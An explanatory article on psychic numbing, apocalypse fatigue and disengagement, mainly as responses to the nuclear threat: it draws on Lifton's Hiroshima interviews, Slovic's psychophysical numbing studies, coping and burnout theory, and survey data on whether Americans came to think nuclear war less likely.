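# Psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and disengagement after long exposure to warnings of catastrophe

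## What do psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and disengagement mean?

Since the 1960s, psychiatrists, psychologists and campaigners have claimed that people who live for years with warnings of catastrophe go numb, tire of the subject or withdraw from it. The claim was first about nuclear war, then also about climate change, and now also about people who work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The oldest name for the effect, *psychic numbing*, comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. *Apocalypse fatigue* comes from arguments around 2009 about climate campaigning. Writers also use *burnout*, *habituation* and *disengagement*, often as if all these terms meant the same thing.

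Psychic numbing, apocalypse fatigue and disengagement mean different things. The differences matter because the main open question is whether long exposure to warnings lowers how likely people think a catastrophe is, or reduces only what they feel, attend to and do.

Ruth, an invented example, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next thirty years at 20%. She worries about it every day and gives one evening a week to a disarmament group. Three years later she has stopped going. There are several possible explanations. She may have decided that war is unlikely, or she may still say 20% but no longer feel anything when she says it. She may worry as much as before but have concluded that the group achieves nothing, or she may be worn out. She may also have stopped for a reason that has little to do with the nuclear threat, such as having twins.

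We can sort these explanations using three quantities. Ruth's *stated estimate* is the probability she gives, when asked, that the catastrophe will happen. Her *worry* is how often and how strongly she feels fear or distress about it. Her *engagement* is the attention, talk, work or political action she gives to the threat. *Disengagement* means a fall in engagement, whether or not her estimate changes, so the word covers every version of Ruth's story, including the twins.

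| Stated estimate | Worry | Engagement | What to call it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Loss of belief; apocalypse fatigue, if distrust of the warnings caused it |
| Holds | Falls | Holds | Psychic numbing or habituation, without disengagement |
| Holds | Falls | Falls | Numbing with disengagement; apocalypse fatigue in the sense of weariness |
| Holds | Stays high | Falls | Disengagement without numbing; burnout or lost efficacy are likely causes |

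*Efficacy* here means the belief that an available action works and that one can carry it out. Other combinations are possible, since someone with a salary and friends in the movement can lose the belief but keep the job. A person's row in the table also doesn't show how they got there. Ruth might be in the first row because she read good arguments that the danger had receded, and it would be strange to call that fatigue.

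A person's stated estimate can also differ from what they believe. Ruth may say 20% in the third year mainly because she said 20% in the first. An estimate that stays the same for years is therefore weaker evidence that her belief hasn't changed than it seems, though still better evidence than her attendance record.

### Numbing, fatigue and habituation

In the interview *War Begets War*, Lifton (2025) defines psychic numbing as "the inability or disinclination to feel". In his theory, it protects a person against overwhelming images of death. He also describes it as alternating with considerable anxiety in people with post-traumatic stress, so a person's answers to a single questionnaire could show numbness or anxiety depending on when they took it.

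How numbing affects belief is less clear. In an undated interview on Columbia University's page *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton says that people took in the hydrogen bomb's capacity to end the world and then suppressed this knowledge, which remained outside their awareness. He adds that pure denial is no longer possible, since some part of the mind recognises nuclear holocaust as a possibility. That puts numbing closer to the second and third rows of the table than to the first. But we can't predict from Lifton's concept what number a numbed person would give a pollster, because the question might bring the knowledge back into awareness, or the person might answer from the part of the mind that has shut it out.

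Apocalypse fatigue has two meanings, which predict different responses. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009) summarises an article by Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who argued that apocalyptic visions of global warming had led many Americans to question the science. On that account, the tone of the warnings lowers people's stated estimate of the risk. The same page quotes the *Christian Science Monitor*, which used the phrase for a weariness that sets in after years of warnings and slow treaty talks. People can feel this weariness and remain entirely convinced of the danger. Because it comes from long exposure, a calm message might tire people too if they heard it often enough.

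*Habituation* means responding less to a stimulus because it has been repeated, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. Lifton's numbing is a defence against something too large to bear, but people can habituate to quite dull things without any protective motive. The two may look identical from outside.

### Coping and burnout

In their 1984 book on stress, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman gave researchers terms for how people deal with a threat. *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) describes how a person first appraises what is at stake, and then what, if anything, can be done. It defines *coping* as the changing thoughts and acts with which the person tries to manage demands that strain or exceed their resources. *Problem-focused coping* aims to change the situation that causes the distress, as when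 Ruth lobbies her member of parliament. *Emotion-focused coping* aims to regulate the distress itself, as when she switches off the news.

Neither problem-focused nor emotion-focused coping is good or bad by definition. Folkman and colleagues insist on this because if only successful efforts counted as coping, it would be circular to say that coping leads to good outcomes. Most people also use both kinds at once. In an earlier study of middle-aged adults, both appeared in over 98% of the stressful episodes participants reported. People leaned towards problem-focused coping when they thought they could change something, and towards emotion-focused coping when they thought they couldn't. One volunteer has almost no power over a nuclear arsenal, so one would expect volunteers to use a good deal of emotion-focused coping.

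One of the scales in the 1986 paper, "distancing", includes items such as refusing to think about the problem too much and trying to forget the whole thing. A person could do either without changing their estimate of the risk. But the scale also includes making light of the situation and looking for the silver lining, and after a few years those habits could plausibly affect the estimate, which the theory does not rule out. The theory also rests on the 1986 data, which come from 75 married couples in California who described the most stressful event of the past week in five monthly interviews. Unlike a bad week at work, the nuclear threat has so far had no end.

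Burnout has a narrower meaning than its everyday use suggests. The psychologist Christina Maslach divides it into exhaustion, cynicism towards the work and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) uses much the same division and attributes the syndrome to "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition, and it reserves the term for work. A schoolteacher who can't face another article about sea levels therefore does not have burnout in this sense. A full-time organiser at a disarmament charity may well have it, and Ruth, who volunteers there one evening a week, is a borderline case.

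The cynicism in both definitions is about the job. An organiser can come to think that her charity's reports are ignored and still believe their warnings. She would then belong in the fourth row of the table, and if she resigned, her manager would be wrong to conclude that she had stopped believing in the danger.

### Psychophysical numbing and the refugee camps

The psychologist Paul Slovic studies an effect with a confusingly similar name. *Psychophysical numbing* is the weakening response to each further life as the number at risk grows. The idea comes from the study of the senses, where the felt strength of a stimulus, ψ, often follows a power law of its physical strength φ:

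ψ = kφᵝ

with β below 1. If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, which appeared in a journal in 1997, cite an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls, with a β of 0.32. At that value a war with nine times the dead seems only about twice as large. (The manuscript's own gloss is three times as large, which would need a β of 0.5.) When the experimenters expressed the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing all but vanished.

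In their own first study, 54 students imagined being a government official choosing among four programmes that cost about the same. One would improve roads and one would create jobs. The other two would each bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera and save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared the programmes in pairs, but never compared the two water programmes with each other. On a scale that ran six points in either direction, they preferred the small-camp programme to roads and jobs by an average of 0.45 points, but preferred roads and jobs to the large-camp programme by an average of 0.20. Most students understood that both water programmes would save the same number of lives. When the researchers then asked where it was better to save them, 44% said the smaller camp, 42% saw no difference and 14% said the larger.

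In a second study, 162 students judged camps one at a time. A water-purification plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. The students chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. The analysis left out the 17% who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found no sign that the students marked down the large camps with the least water most heavily. The students should have done so if they had sensible reasons for preferring small camps, such as the risk that a little water would start a riot in a huge, desperate camp or that the people it cured would catch cholera again.

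Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both studies with 4,799 participants in the United States and Britain. The second study replicated twice. The first gave the opposite result all three times, with participants preferring to save the same number of lives in the larger camp. The effect therefore seems real when people judge one disaster at a time, but it can reverse when they compare programmes in pairs. The original research had already shown that format mattered. In its third study, on funding for medical treatments, most students required more lives saved before they would fund a treatment for a deadlier disease, but only about 16% ranked treatments by the proportion of patients saved when shown the numbers of lives saved.

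None of this involves long exposure. The students answered one questionnaire about a disaster that threatened other people, and nobody asked them to estimate any probabilities. Psychophysical numbing could help explain why a billion possible deaths did not move Ruth a thousand times more than a million on her first evening with the group. It does not explain why she left after three years. According to a footnote in the 1997 work, Lifton's numbing is emotional and helps survivors and rescue workers to function, while psychophysical numbing is more a matter of perception and may make decisions worse.

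Later writers, including Slovic, have blurred that line. He used Lifton's term in the title of *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (2006), and in *Valuing life* (2024) he applies it to the refugee-camp results. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* makes the reverse mistake, crediting Lifton with introducing "psychophysical numbing". Its data show why the two concepts need separating. As reported cases and deaths rose, Twitter users wrote fewer emotional words, even though their posts reflected a growing awareness of how grave things were. This resembles the middle rows of the table, but the users were facing larger numbers and had also lived with the pandemic for longer, so either could explain the decline in emotional words.

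### Why belief matters separately for forecasts

A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can check within a season whether it rains on about one in five such days. Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe this way. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of nuclear war within thirty years at 20%, a veteran of her group puts it at 5%, and no war occurs. Peace had an 80% chance by Ruth's estimate and a 95% chance by the veteran's, a ratio of about 1.19. An onlooker who began undecided between the two would now favour the veteran by 54 to 46, so thirty years of peace would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. A war would have favoured Ruth's estimate by four to one, but that evidence would have come too late to be useful.

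If years of exposure pushed estimates down for reasons unrelated to the danger, scoring the forecasts would not expose the error in time. The veteran's 5% would look like experienced judgement, and a government or donor might reasonably prefer it to Ruth's 20%. If exposure reduces only worry and engagement, the veteran's estimate is no more or less accurate than before, and the harm is that work goes undone. Rest or a better-chosen task might bring a tired volunteer back, but neither would correct a biased forecast.

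A group's average can also move when no member changes their mind. *Drop-out*, the departure of people from a field, a survey or a forecasting panel, changes whose estimates are counted. If ten members of a group put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and ten put it at 5%, the average is 12.5%. If half of the more worried ten burn out and leave, it falls to 10%. A researcher who polled only the remaining fifteen would find a lower average than the whole group gave three years earlier, even if none of the fifteen had changed their estimate.

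## What did Robert Jay Lifton claim about Hiroshima and the nuclear age?

Lifton based his theory of psychic numbing on interviews with Hiroshima survivors, then extended it to people who had only read about an atomic bombing. The extension, which is the part relevant to people who live with warnings of catastrophe, rests mostly on argument.

### The Hiroshima interviews

Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. There he met Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist at the city's university who had been studying the survivors, known as *hibakusha*. According to *Nuclear Minds* (Zwigenberg, 2023), Kubo told him that the survivors' disaster had no clear end, since they feared they could fall ill and die at any time. He said they seemed reasonably calm, even when they discussed bomb tests, but certain stimuli made them very anxious. Lifton found the conversation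 unsatisfying and decided to do the research himself.

Lifton spent six months conducting intensive interviews with 75 Hiroshima survivors, most of them on tape, according to his 1970 account in Partisan Review. He chose about half of the survivors at random from an official list and the rest because they had been active for years in problems connected with the bomb. The interviews became the main material for his book *Death in Life* (1967).

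The sample limits what we can learn, because half of these people had stayed involved in issues related to the bomb for years and so were hardly disengaged. The comparisons that Lifton (1970) lists are also all with other survivors, of Nazi persecution, medieval plagues, natural disasters and ordinary bereavement. Comparing them with people of the same age in a Japanese city that had escaped bombing would have shown more clearly how much of what he heard was due to the bomb.

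Lifton argued that people's feelings shut down during the disaster because they faced more death than they could take in. He called this *psychic closing-off* and thought it protective, but in many survivors it outlasted the emergency and became a lasting numbness. In *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age*, Lifton (2001) describes what the survivors went through as a lifelong immersion in death. It began with the mass of deaths at the moment of the blast and continued with radiation sickness within days or weeks, then decades of fear of leukaemia and other cancers. Many survivors came to feel "as if dead", partly because they identified so closely with those the bomb had killed.

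The social critic Paul Goodman, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in March 1968, thought Lifton made too much of guilt and neurotic defences. He saw little hatred or anger in the interviews and almost no suicide. To him, the survivors sounded astonished, as if they were no longer sure they had a world at all. An astonished person might also seem emotionally flat to an interviewer without having shut anything out.

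Lifton thought survivors could recover from the numbness. In a 2023 interview with Michigan Public, he described survivors who emerged from silence and numbing as they talked to him, and said that repeatedly telling the details had been crucial to healing for some of them.

Lifton's first interviews in Hiroshima left him shocked, anxious and unable to sleep. According to Truthdig's *The Examination of Evil*, the anxiety lifted on its own after a few days and he could work through his questions calmly. He compared this calm to a surgeon's detachment and considered it psychic numbing. It could equally have been habituation, since he heard similar stories every day and reacted less each time. Either way, he did not see the danger as smaller or do less about it. He had left the city's bomb museum thinking the same thing might happen again everywhere, with far larger bombs, and he spent decades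 campaigning against them.

### People who never saw a bomb

*Death in Life* already contained the wider claim. Near its end Lifton calls psychic numbing "one of the great problems of our age". He developed the idea in 1982, in the article *Beyond psychic numbing* and in *Indefensible Weapons*, a book he wrote with Richard Falk, a professor of law at Princeton. Connery (1983), in a review of the book, sets out its psychological argument, and Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, fills in several steps. Put together, the argument runs like this:

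1. Nuclear weapons have given people an image of extinction. Earlier generations could expect human life to go on after their own deaths, and this gave them a sense of continuity which the weapons threaten.
2. The mind cannot hold that image. It rebels against it, and also has no experience from which to construct it.
3. People therefore numb their feelings about the weapons.
4. They go on knowing about the weapons all the same, so they lead a "double life" of normal existence and imagery of extinction.
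5. Numbing prevents an effective reaction to a real menace, and the result is passivity.

The claim about extinction is plausible enough. As Lifton points out, we buy life insurance and write wills because we can picture a world that continues without us. It is much harder to picture no human world.

The claim that we cannot hold the image could mean that it is too terrible to bear or that we lack the material to form it. When survey researchers asked Americans in 1954 and again in 1982 to imagine a nuclear war, people described mostly abstract ruin and wrecked property, while Hiroshima's survivors talk almost entirely about human misery. Either idea would explain this difference. Films and testimony should help people feel something if they lack material, but should make them shut down harder if the image is unbearable. Lifton's remedy was to break through the numbing by imagining the real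 consequences, which suits a lack of material much better than an unbearable image. He also reports that members of his lecture audiences were so absorbed by his account of Hiroshima that they resented the speakers who came after him. They had chosen to attend, but they could evidently bear a good deal of horror for an evening.

Lifton's inference from survivors to the public is weaker still. He thought survivors went numb because they had experienced too much, but Connery reports his view that the rest of us have numbed ourselves more easily because we have no real experience of what the weapons do. Both could be true, but they would then probably be different processes, and interviews about surviving a bombing give little evidence about the effects of anticipating one. Hiroshima survivors also had reasons to withdraw that the American public did not. Many had lost relatives, and they belonged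 to a group that others regarded as tainted. They might also have radiation damage, and Zwigenberg notes that nobody at the time understood how it was linked to psychiatric symptoms.

Lifton's own chronology raises a further problem for the idea that overwhelming images cause numbing. In the 2001 essay he says that American nuclear anxiety was widely visible just after Hiroshima, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and during the protests of the mid-1980s. In the decade after the Cold War he found "little but torpor". If overwhelming images were the cause, one would expect the opposite, with the most numbness in the mid-1980s, when the images were everywhere, and the least in the quiet 1990s. He could answer that numbness is the normal state and only loud threats break through it, but then being overwhelmed would not be the cause. A simpler explanation is that people worry when leaders threaten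 each other and worry less when they stop. Lifton accepts that some of the relief after the Cold War was a response to a real improvement.

Passivity does not follow reliably from numbing either. Lifton went numb and worked harder. A person can also be frightened and do nothing because she sees nothing useful to do. An episode in Lifton's 1987 essay also suggests that not everybody expected awareness of the danger to paralyse people. In 1956 a panel advising the US government on civil defence warned against stressing the possibility of annihilation. It feared that this would make most people want to avoid nuclear war at any cost, and so weaken support for policies that risked one. Like Lifton, the panel expected awareness to produce opposition, but it regarded this as a danger. The government showed little enthusiasm for the programme of calming discussions that the panel proposed, so nobody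 found out whether it would have worked.

### Can silence be evidence of numbing?

Suppose Ruth, the disarmament volunteer, has a neighbour who never mentions nuclear war. He may be numb, but he may also think war is unlikely, be busy, or consider the subject bad manners. If nine in ten numb people never mention it, and the same is true of people who think war is unlikely, his silence gives us no reason to favour either explanation.

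Writers who used Lifton's idea did not always consider other explanations. *Mythology and Nuclear Strategy*, an essay from 1984, opens with the question of why so few Americans know terms such as "counterforce", which Pentagon planners use every day, and gives psychic numbing as the obvious answer. But people may not know these terms simply because they are specialist vocabulary, just as most people don't know the vocabulary of reinsurance.

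Goodman had noticed the difficulty in 1968, when he wrote that some critics might object to the psychoanalytic trick of catching the patient "coming and going", so that both mentioning a thing and failing to mention it confirm the diagnosis. He himself believed that people really are like that. Lifton made the problem worse in 1987 by writing that we cannot attribute any particular symptom solely to the nuclear threat, but also that nothing in a person's existence is "completely free of that shadow". It is hard to think of an observation that would count against both claims.

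We can test the theory by measuring numbing by something other than silence. Kubo's remark about the survivors suggests one way. If calm people are holding down a fear, the right stimulus should bring it out, whereas people who never had the fear should stay calm. We could also ask people how likely they think a nuclear war is. Numb people should still acknowledge the danger, while people who are calm because they think the danger is small should give a low number. Survey researchers did ask this, and their results test the theory better than anything in Lifton's own writing.

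Calling someone "numb" also implies a judgement about the danger. Lifton told Public Seminar that complacency means "insufficient fear of what is actually dangerous". To call Ruth's neighbour complacent in this sense, we first have to know how dangerous the situation is, which we can't learn from his feelings. His calm is reasonable if the chance of war is one in ten thousand, but not if it is one in five.

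### What the theory implies for belief

Lifton is fairly clear that people who have become numb to nuclear weapons still know about them. "We know that the weapons are around", he writes in 2001, but our minds no longer connect with them or with the danger. He adds that we can live as though the weapons pose no danger, which is a claim about conduct. On this reading, his theory does not predict that people will state a lower probability of nuclear war after years of warnings, and it would need a further assumption to explain a study that found such a fall.

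According to Connery, Lifton thought that people hold a set of illusions about nuclear war because they feel helpless about the weapons and refuse to face that feeling. They believe that governments could keep such a war limited, that shelters and evacuation plans would protect them, or that society would recover. In 1987 he called the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, the "grand illusion" that replaced all the smaller ones. Most of these beliefs concern how bad a nuclear war would be. Someone who trusts the shield could still put the chance of war at 20% but the chance of their own city's destruction at 2%. A questionnaire about the likelihood of war could therefore miss a change that a question about annihilation would detect.

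Lifton was not interested in numbers and never turned these ideas into a numerical prediction. In 1986, new research cast doubt on the early findings about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block the sun and destroy plant life. Lifton replied in a note that nuclear winter mattered psychologically because it stood for the idea of a "nuclear end", whether or not it would really end all life on earth. That is a reasonable position for someone who studies images, but it does not explore the link between the image and a person's estimate of the risk.

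### People who work with the weapons

Lifton thought that numbing took a special form in professionals. In *Death in Life* he suggested that weapons makers combine a technical focus with a sense of ideological duty, and that together these shut out any emotional perception of what the weapons do. By 1987 he had a more elaborate theory, based on his study of Nazi doctors, which he called *doubling*, in which a nuclear strategist forms a second, "nuclear weapons self" that functions at work somewhat separately from his ordinary self. This second self protects him from anxiety about death and, above all, from guilt. He transfers his conscience to the weapons programme, so that building the weapons becomes his duty. Colleagues who share the same unexamined assumptions help sustain the second self, as do money and prestige. Lifton stressed that he was applying the same psychological mechanism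 to strategists, not equating them with Nazi doctors.

A hostile review of his later book with Eric Markusen, First Things' *The Counterculture's New Mind*, objects that this analysis leaves out what the two groups intended. The doctors took part in the crimes of a horrible regime, while the weapons scientists were trying to deter aggression by such a regime. This moral objection also matters psychologically, because a strategist who sincerely believes that his weapons prevent war has a reason to sleep well that requires no second self. If he is wrong about deterrence, we need to argue with him about that, and Lifton's diagnosis makes it easy to skip the argument.

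Lifton had said that he needed some "selective numbing" to carry out his research. Goodman offered another explanation, that a researcher chooses such a task because he is already numb. The same could be true of strategists. Weapons laboratories and planning staffs may attract people who were never much troubled by the thought of nuclear war, or keep those people and lose the others. If so, their calm is weak evidence of what years of exposure do. To find out, researchers would have to question recruits before they started work and again some years later, including those who had left.

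### When numbing helps

Lifton never regarded all numbing as harmful. He thought that surgeons and Red Cross rescue teams need some of it, and that he had needed it himself. By the mid-1980s some writers who advised the antinuclear movement had built on this idea. They argued that partial numbing can help people act, while total and chronic numbing paralyses them, because the struggle not to feel uses up the energy they need for action. They compared numbing to a strong medicine for fear and thought that most people had taken an overdose.

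Helen Caldicott, the paediatrician who revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, is a good example of milder psychic numbing. Her standard speech described what a nuclear warhead would do to the town where she was speaking, and thousands of activists said they became involved after hearing it. Yet she admitted that she thought about nuclear war only when she wrote or talked about it, and otherwise got on with things like sewing for her children and making cakes.

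The advisers disagreed with Lifton's remedy. They thought fear might engage people who had never considered the subject, but that people already numb from fear would only become more numb if they heard the burns described again. They recommended reducing the fear by giving people something to be angry about, someone to protect, grounds for hope and an easy first step. Neither side had much direct evidence. Most experiments on frightening messages had tried to persuade indifferent people to brush their teeth or wear a seat belt, and few had produced much fear.

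In 1984 Jane Wales, the executive director of Caldicott's group, said that the time for the speech had passed. She and her colleagues had realised this one evening when someone in the audience interrupted it to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The audience member had kept the knowledge, as Lifton's theory predicts, but does not sound numb, and was complaining about not knowing how to make a difference.

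## Did people living under the nuclear threat come to think war less likely?

People living under the nuclear threat probably did not come to think war much less likely. Americans in the early 1980s gave nuclear war somewhat lower odds than Americans in the 1950s had given another world war, but the two questions differed enough to explain most of the gap. Worry and political activity changed far more than these estimates did.

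Much of the evidence comes from *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review by the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986). The review drew on more than 50 studies going back to 1945, mainly surveys of American adults. Several of the studies were unpublished conference papers and some covered a single city, so no one figure deserves much weight.

### What the typical American believed, felt and did

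In 1983 Gallup asked Americans how likely a nuclear war was within ten years. About a quarter thought it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. When other researchers asked for the chance of a nuclear war within the respondent's lifetime, the average answer was about one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. About 70% of people rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

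Fiske combined the Pittsburgh estimate with the survival figures and concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Most people would be very upset by a cancer diagnosis that carried the same risk of death. Yet Americans seldom thought about nuclear war, though they reported fear when an interviewer raised it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most people had not written to a politician, signed a petition or given money to a campaign.

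People who give high estimates of the chance of war but worry little and do nothing fit the third row of the table, numbing with disengagement, only if they used to worry more. Fiske (1987) suggested in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* that many of these reactions are also how citizens respond to other political issues. Most people pay little attention to politics and do little beyond voting. They also doubted that they could do anything to prevent a war, and if they were right, their inaction was not irrational. Fiske warned psychologists studying the subject about *false consensus*, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. A worried psychologist can easily conclude that everyone else is worried too and is suppressing it.

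Fiske's explanation accounts for the inaction better than for the calm, because people worry about many things they can't prevent. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes a 1983 survey in which 913 Californian teenagers rated 20 possible worries. A parent's death came first, and nuclear war came third, with 58% worried about it. Yet when researchers in the Chicago area asked 356 high-school students an open question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear issues. The samples differed, but it seems that many young people worried about nuclear war when a questionnaire listed it and didn't think of it unprompted. That fits inattention better than numbing, since a list of worries is unlikely to break down a psychological defence.

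### Activists, survivalists and soldiers

Fiske's account of the people who did act relied heavily on a 1983 study by the psychologists Tyler and McGraw. Antinuclear activists lobbied politicians and gave money to campaigns, while survivalists built shelters and stored food and water. Both groups thought nuclear war relatively probable. The activists believed that citizens could prevent a war but that nobody would survive one. The survivalists thought they could survive a war, though not prevent it, and did not report being worried.

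People's estimates of the risk of war therefore can't explain why one person lobbied Congress and another dug a shelter. Their beliefs about which action would work explain the difference much better. It is less clear whether activists gave higher estimates than the general public. Tyler and McGraw found that they did, as did one other study, but Fiske cites her own Pittsburgh survey as an exception. Several studies found that activists had a stronger sense of political efficacy. Activists also thought about nuclear war unusually often, though only for several minutes a day.

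There is no sign that activists give lower estimates of the chance of war than everyone else, as we might expect if years of attention to a threat lowered people's estimates. But this is weak evidence, because people who think war is likely have more reason to join a disarmament group, and the group's average would stay high if members who stopped thinking so left.

Soldiers are another group with long exposure, since some of them train for nuclear war. *The Prospect of Nuclear War* (Thompson, 1992) reports a study from early 1990 of 33 male Canadian soldiers and 65 university students. The soldiers put the chance of a nuclear war in the near future at 2.7%, and the students put it at 5.2%. Thompson suggested that the soldiers' survival training might explain their lower estimate, or that a low estimate might help them cope with the thought that there is no real defence. Another explanation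 is that 36 of the students were women, who gave nuclear war higher odds than the men in either group did.

### Probability, efficacy and distress

*The possibility of nuclear war*, a study from the California School of Professional Psychology, tested Lazarus and Folkman's theory of coping on 67 women and 49 men. Participants who thought nuclear war more likely tended to be more distressed. Those who trusted political leaders tended to be less distressed, as did those who used distancing, the habit of refusing to dwell on a problem. The participants were better educated than most Americans. Each answered a questionnaire only once, so we can't tell whether distancing reduced their distress or whether people who felt little distress found it easy not to dwell on the subject.

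People's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are only loosely related to their distress about it. Another research group, whose unpublished work Fiske cites, sorted people by their stance towards the nuclear threat. The "altruistic fatalists" thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, but reported little anxiety and believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. The "disarmists" reported the most worry. Nobody knows whether the fatalists had ever been frightened.

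More surprisingly, those of the 116 adults who believed citizens could reduce the danger were more distressed than the others. Young people elsewhere showed the same pattern. In a Finnish survey of 6,851 adolescents, those confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it. In a Toronto survey of more than a thousand students, those who felt fear every day also felt more able to influence politics, while those who said they were not afraid at all expressed the most helplessness.

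The Toronto students who felt unafraid but helpless are perhaps the best survey evidence for something like Lifton's numbing, since he thought that people avoid the subject partly because they feel helpless. But teenagers with no interest in politics would also report little fear and little influence. The unafraid, helpless group also showed the least interest in planning for their own future. That is harder to explain by a lack of interest in politics, although general apathy would explain it.

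### Did estimates fall between the 1950s and the 1980s?

In a 1954 survey, Americans put the chance of another world war at about 50/50 on average, and they overwhelmingly believed that such a war would be nuclear. Fiske compared this with estimates from the early 1980s and concluded that people had come to see war as somewhat less likely. The decline could easily come from the wording, because the 1954 question asked about world war, not nuclear war specifically. Someone who gave a world war a 50% chance in 1954 and thought it 80% likely to go nuclear would have implicitly given nuclear war a 40% chance, which lies between the later figures from Pittsburgh and Chicago.

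The time span in the question matters even more. Taken together, the soldiers and students in Thompson's 1990 study put the chance of nuclear war at 4.5% for the near future and 42.7% for the distant future. We therefore can't use a poll about the next ten years to extend a trend that began with a question about the respondent's lifetime. The surveys Fiske compared were also almost thirty years apart, so even if the fall was real, we can't tell whether it came before, during or after the period when the public lost interest.

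Other beliefs became more pessimistic. In the 1950s, about 40% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, compared with about 70% in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% expected the military to protect the country completely or prevent heavy damage, but by the 1980s people no longer believed it could. Lifton had argued that people protect themselves with illusions about limited wars and shelters. This evidence suggests that Americans gave up some of those illusions during the decades when they were supposedly growing numb, presumably because the weapons had become much more powerful.

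The best repeated survey covers a short period, from 1976 to 1982. Each year, Jerald Bachman and his colleagues asked between about 16,700 and 18,900 American high-school seniors how often they worried about nuclear war, and whether they agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime.

| High-school seniors | 1976 | 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- |
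| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled, while the share who expected annihilation rose by about half. In 1976, boys who expected annihilation outnumbered those who often worried by more than three to one. By 1982, the two groups were nearly equal in size.

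Bachman's team questioned a new class every year, so we can't tell from the figures how one person changes after long exposure. They do show that concern could rise quickly more than thirty years into the nuclear age. The most likely reason is that the world looked more dangerous. According to *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls from the early Reagan years, the public thought that relations between the two superpowers had deteriorated since the early 1970s.

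### Why concern collapsed after 1963

Concern about nuclear war had collapsed once before. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of 1963 to 1980, found the same decline in magazine articles, novels, films and protest. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 turned up.

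None of these figures measures how likely people thought war was. Mueller (1996), in a conference paper on public opinion and foreign policy, calls the "most important problem" question "something of a contest", and after 1965 nuclear war had to compete with Vietnam. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to list the nation's two or three most important problems, 63% listed Vietnam and only 2% listed nuclear war. A person could have put the chance of nuclear war at 30% and still have listed Vietnam, since American soldiers were already dying there.

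The largest antinuclear group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), deliberately put the Vietnam War ahead of disarmament. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. SANE's executive director wrote that the group would much rather spend its time on disarmament but saw no real choice until the war ended. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. The group had disengaged from the nuclear threat, but there is no sign that its leaders had become numb or thought nuclear war less likely.

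Boyer found Lifton's idea suggestive but did not think it could explain why concern rose and fell. Americans were very worried from about 1954 to 1963, much less worried until the late 1970s, and very worried again in the early 1980s. If exposure made people more and more numb, an adult who had lived through these years should have been harder to alarm in 1982 than in 1962. Boyer had the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, since they had wanted a compliant public throughout.

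The speed with which fear collapsed also counts against gradual numbing. The Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963, and by January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was writing that the country's mood had changed. Some of the fear that disappeared was of fallout from weapons tests rather than of war. Radioactive strontium from the tests had turned up in wheat and milk in 1959, and scientists had warned of leukaemia and genetic damage. The treaty sent American and Soviet tests underground, so people had good reason to worry less about fallout.

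Their reasons to worry less about war were weaker. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both superpowers continued to improve their weapons. Still, Boyer accepted that relief had "a certain rational basis", because the danger depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. The two governments threatened each other less after the Cuban missile crisis. Even without numbing, treaties and détente would lead a sensible person to lower her estimate of the chance of war at least a little.

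Some people came to think war less likely because of an argument. Deterrence theory, which the US government publicly adopted in the 1960s, held that neither side would attack if the other was certain to destroy it in return. The radical group Students for a Democratic Society assumed in its 1963 manifesto that the Kennedy administration understood the danger and would avoid a nuclear war. In 1967 the writer Ronald Steel wrote that the atom bomb had made a great war "impossible". Boyer thought this showed remarkable faith in the people in charge. He may well have been right, but being persuaded by a bad argument is different from psychic numbing.

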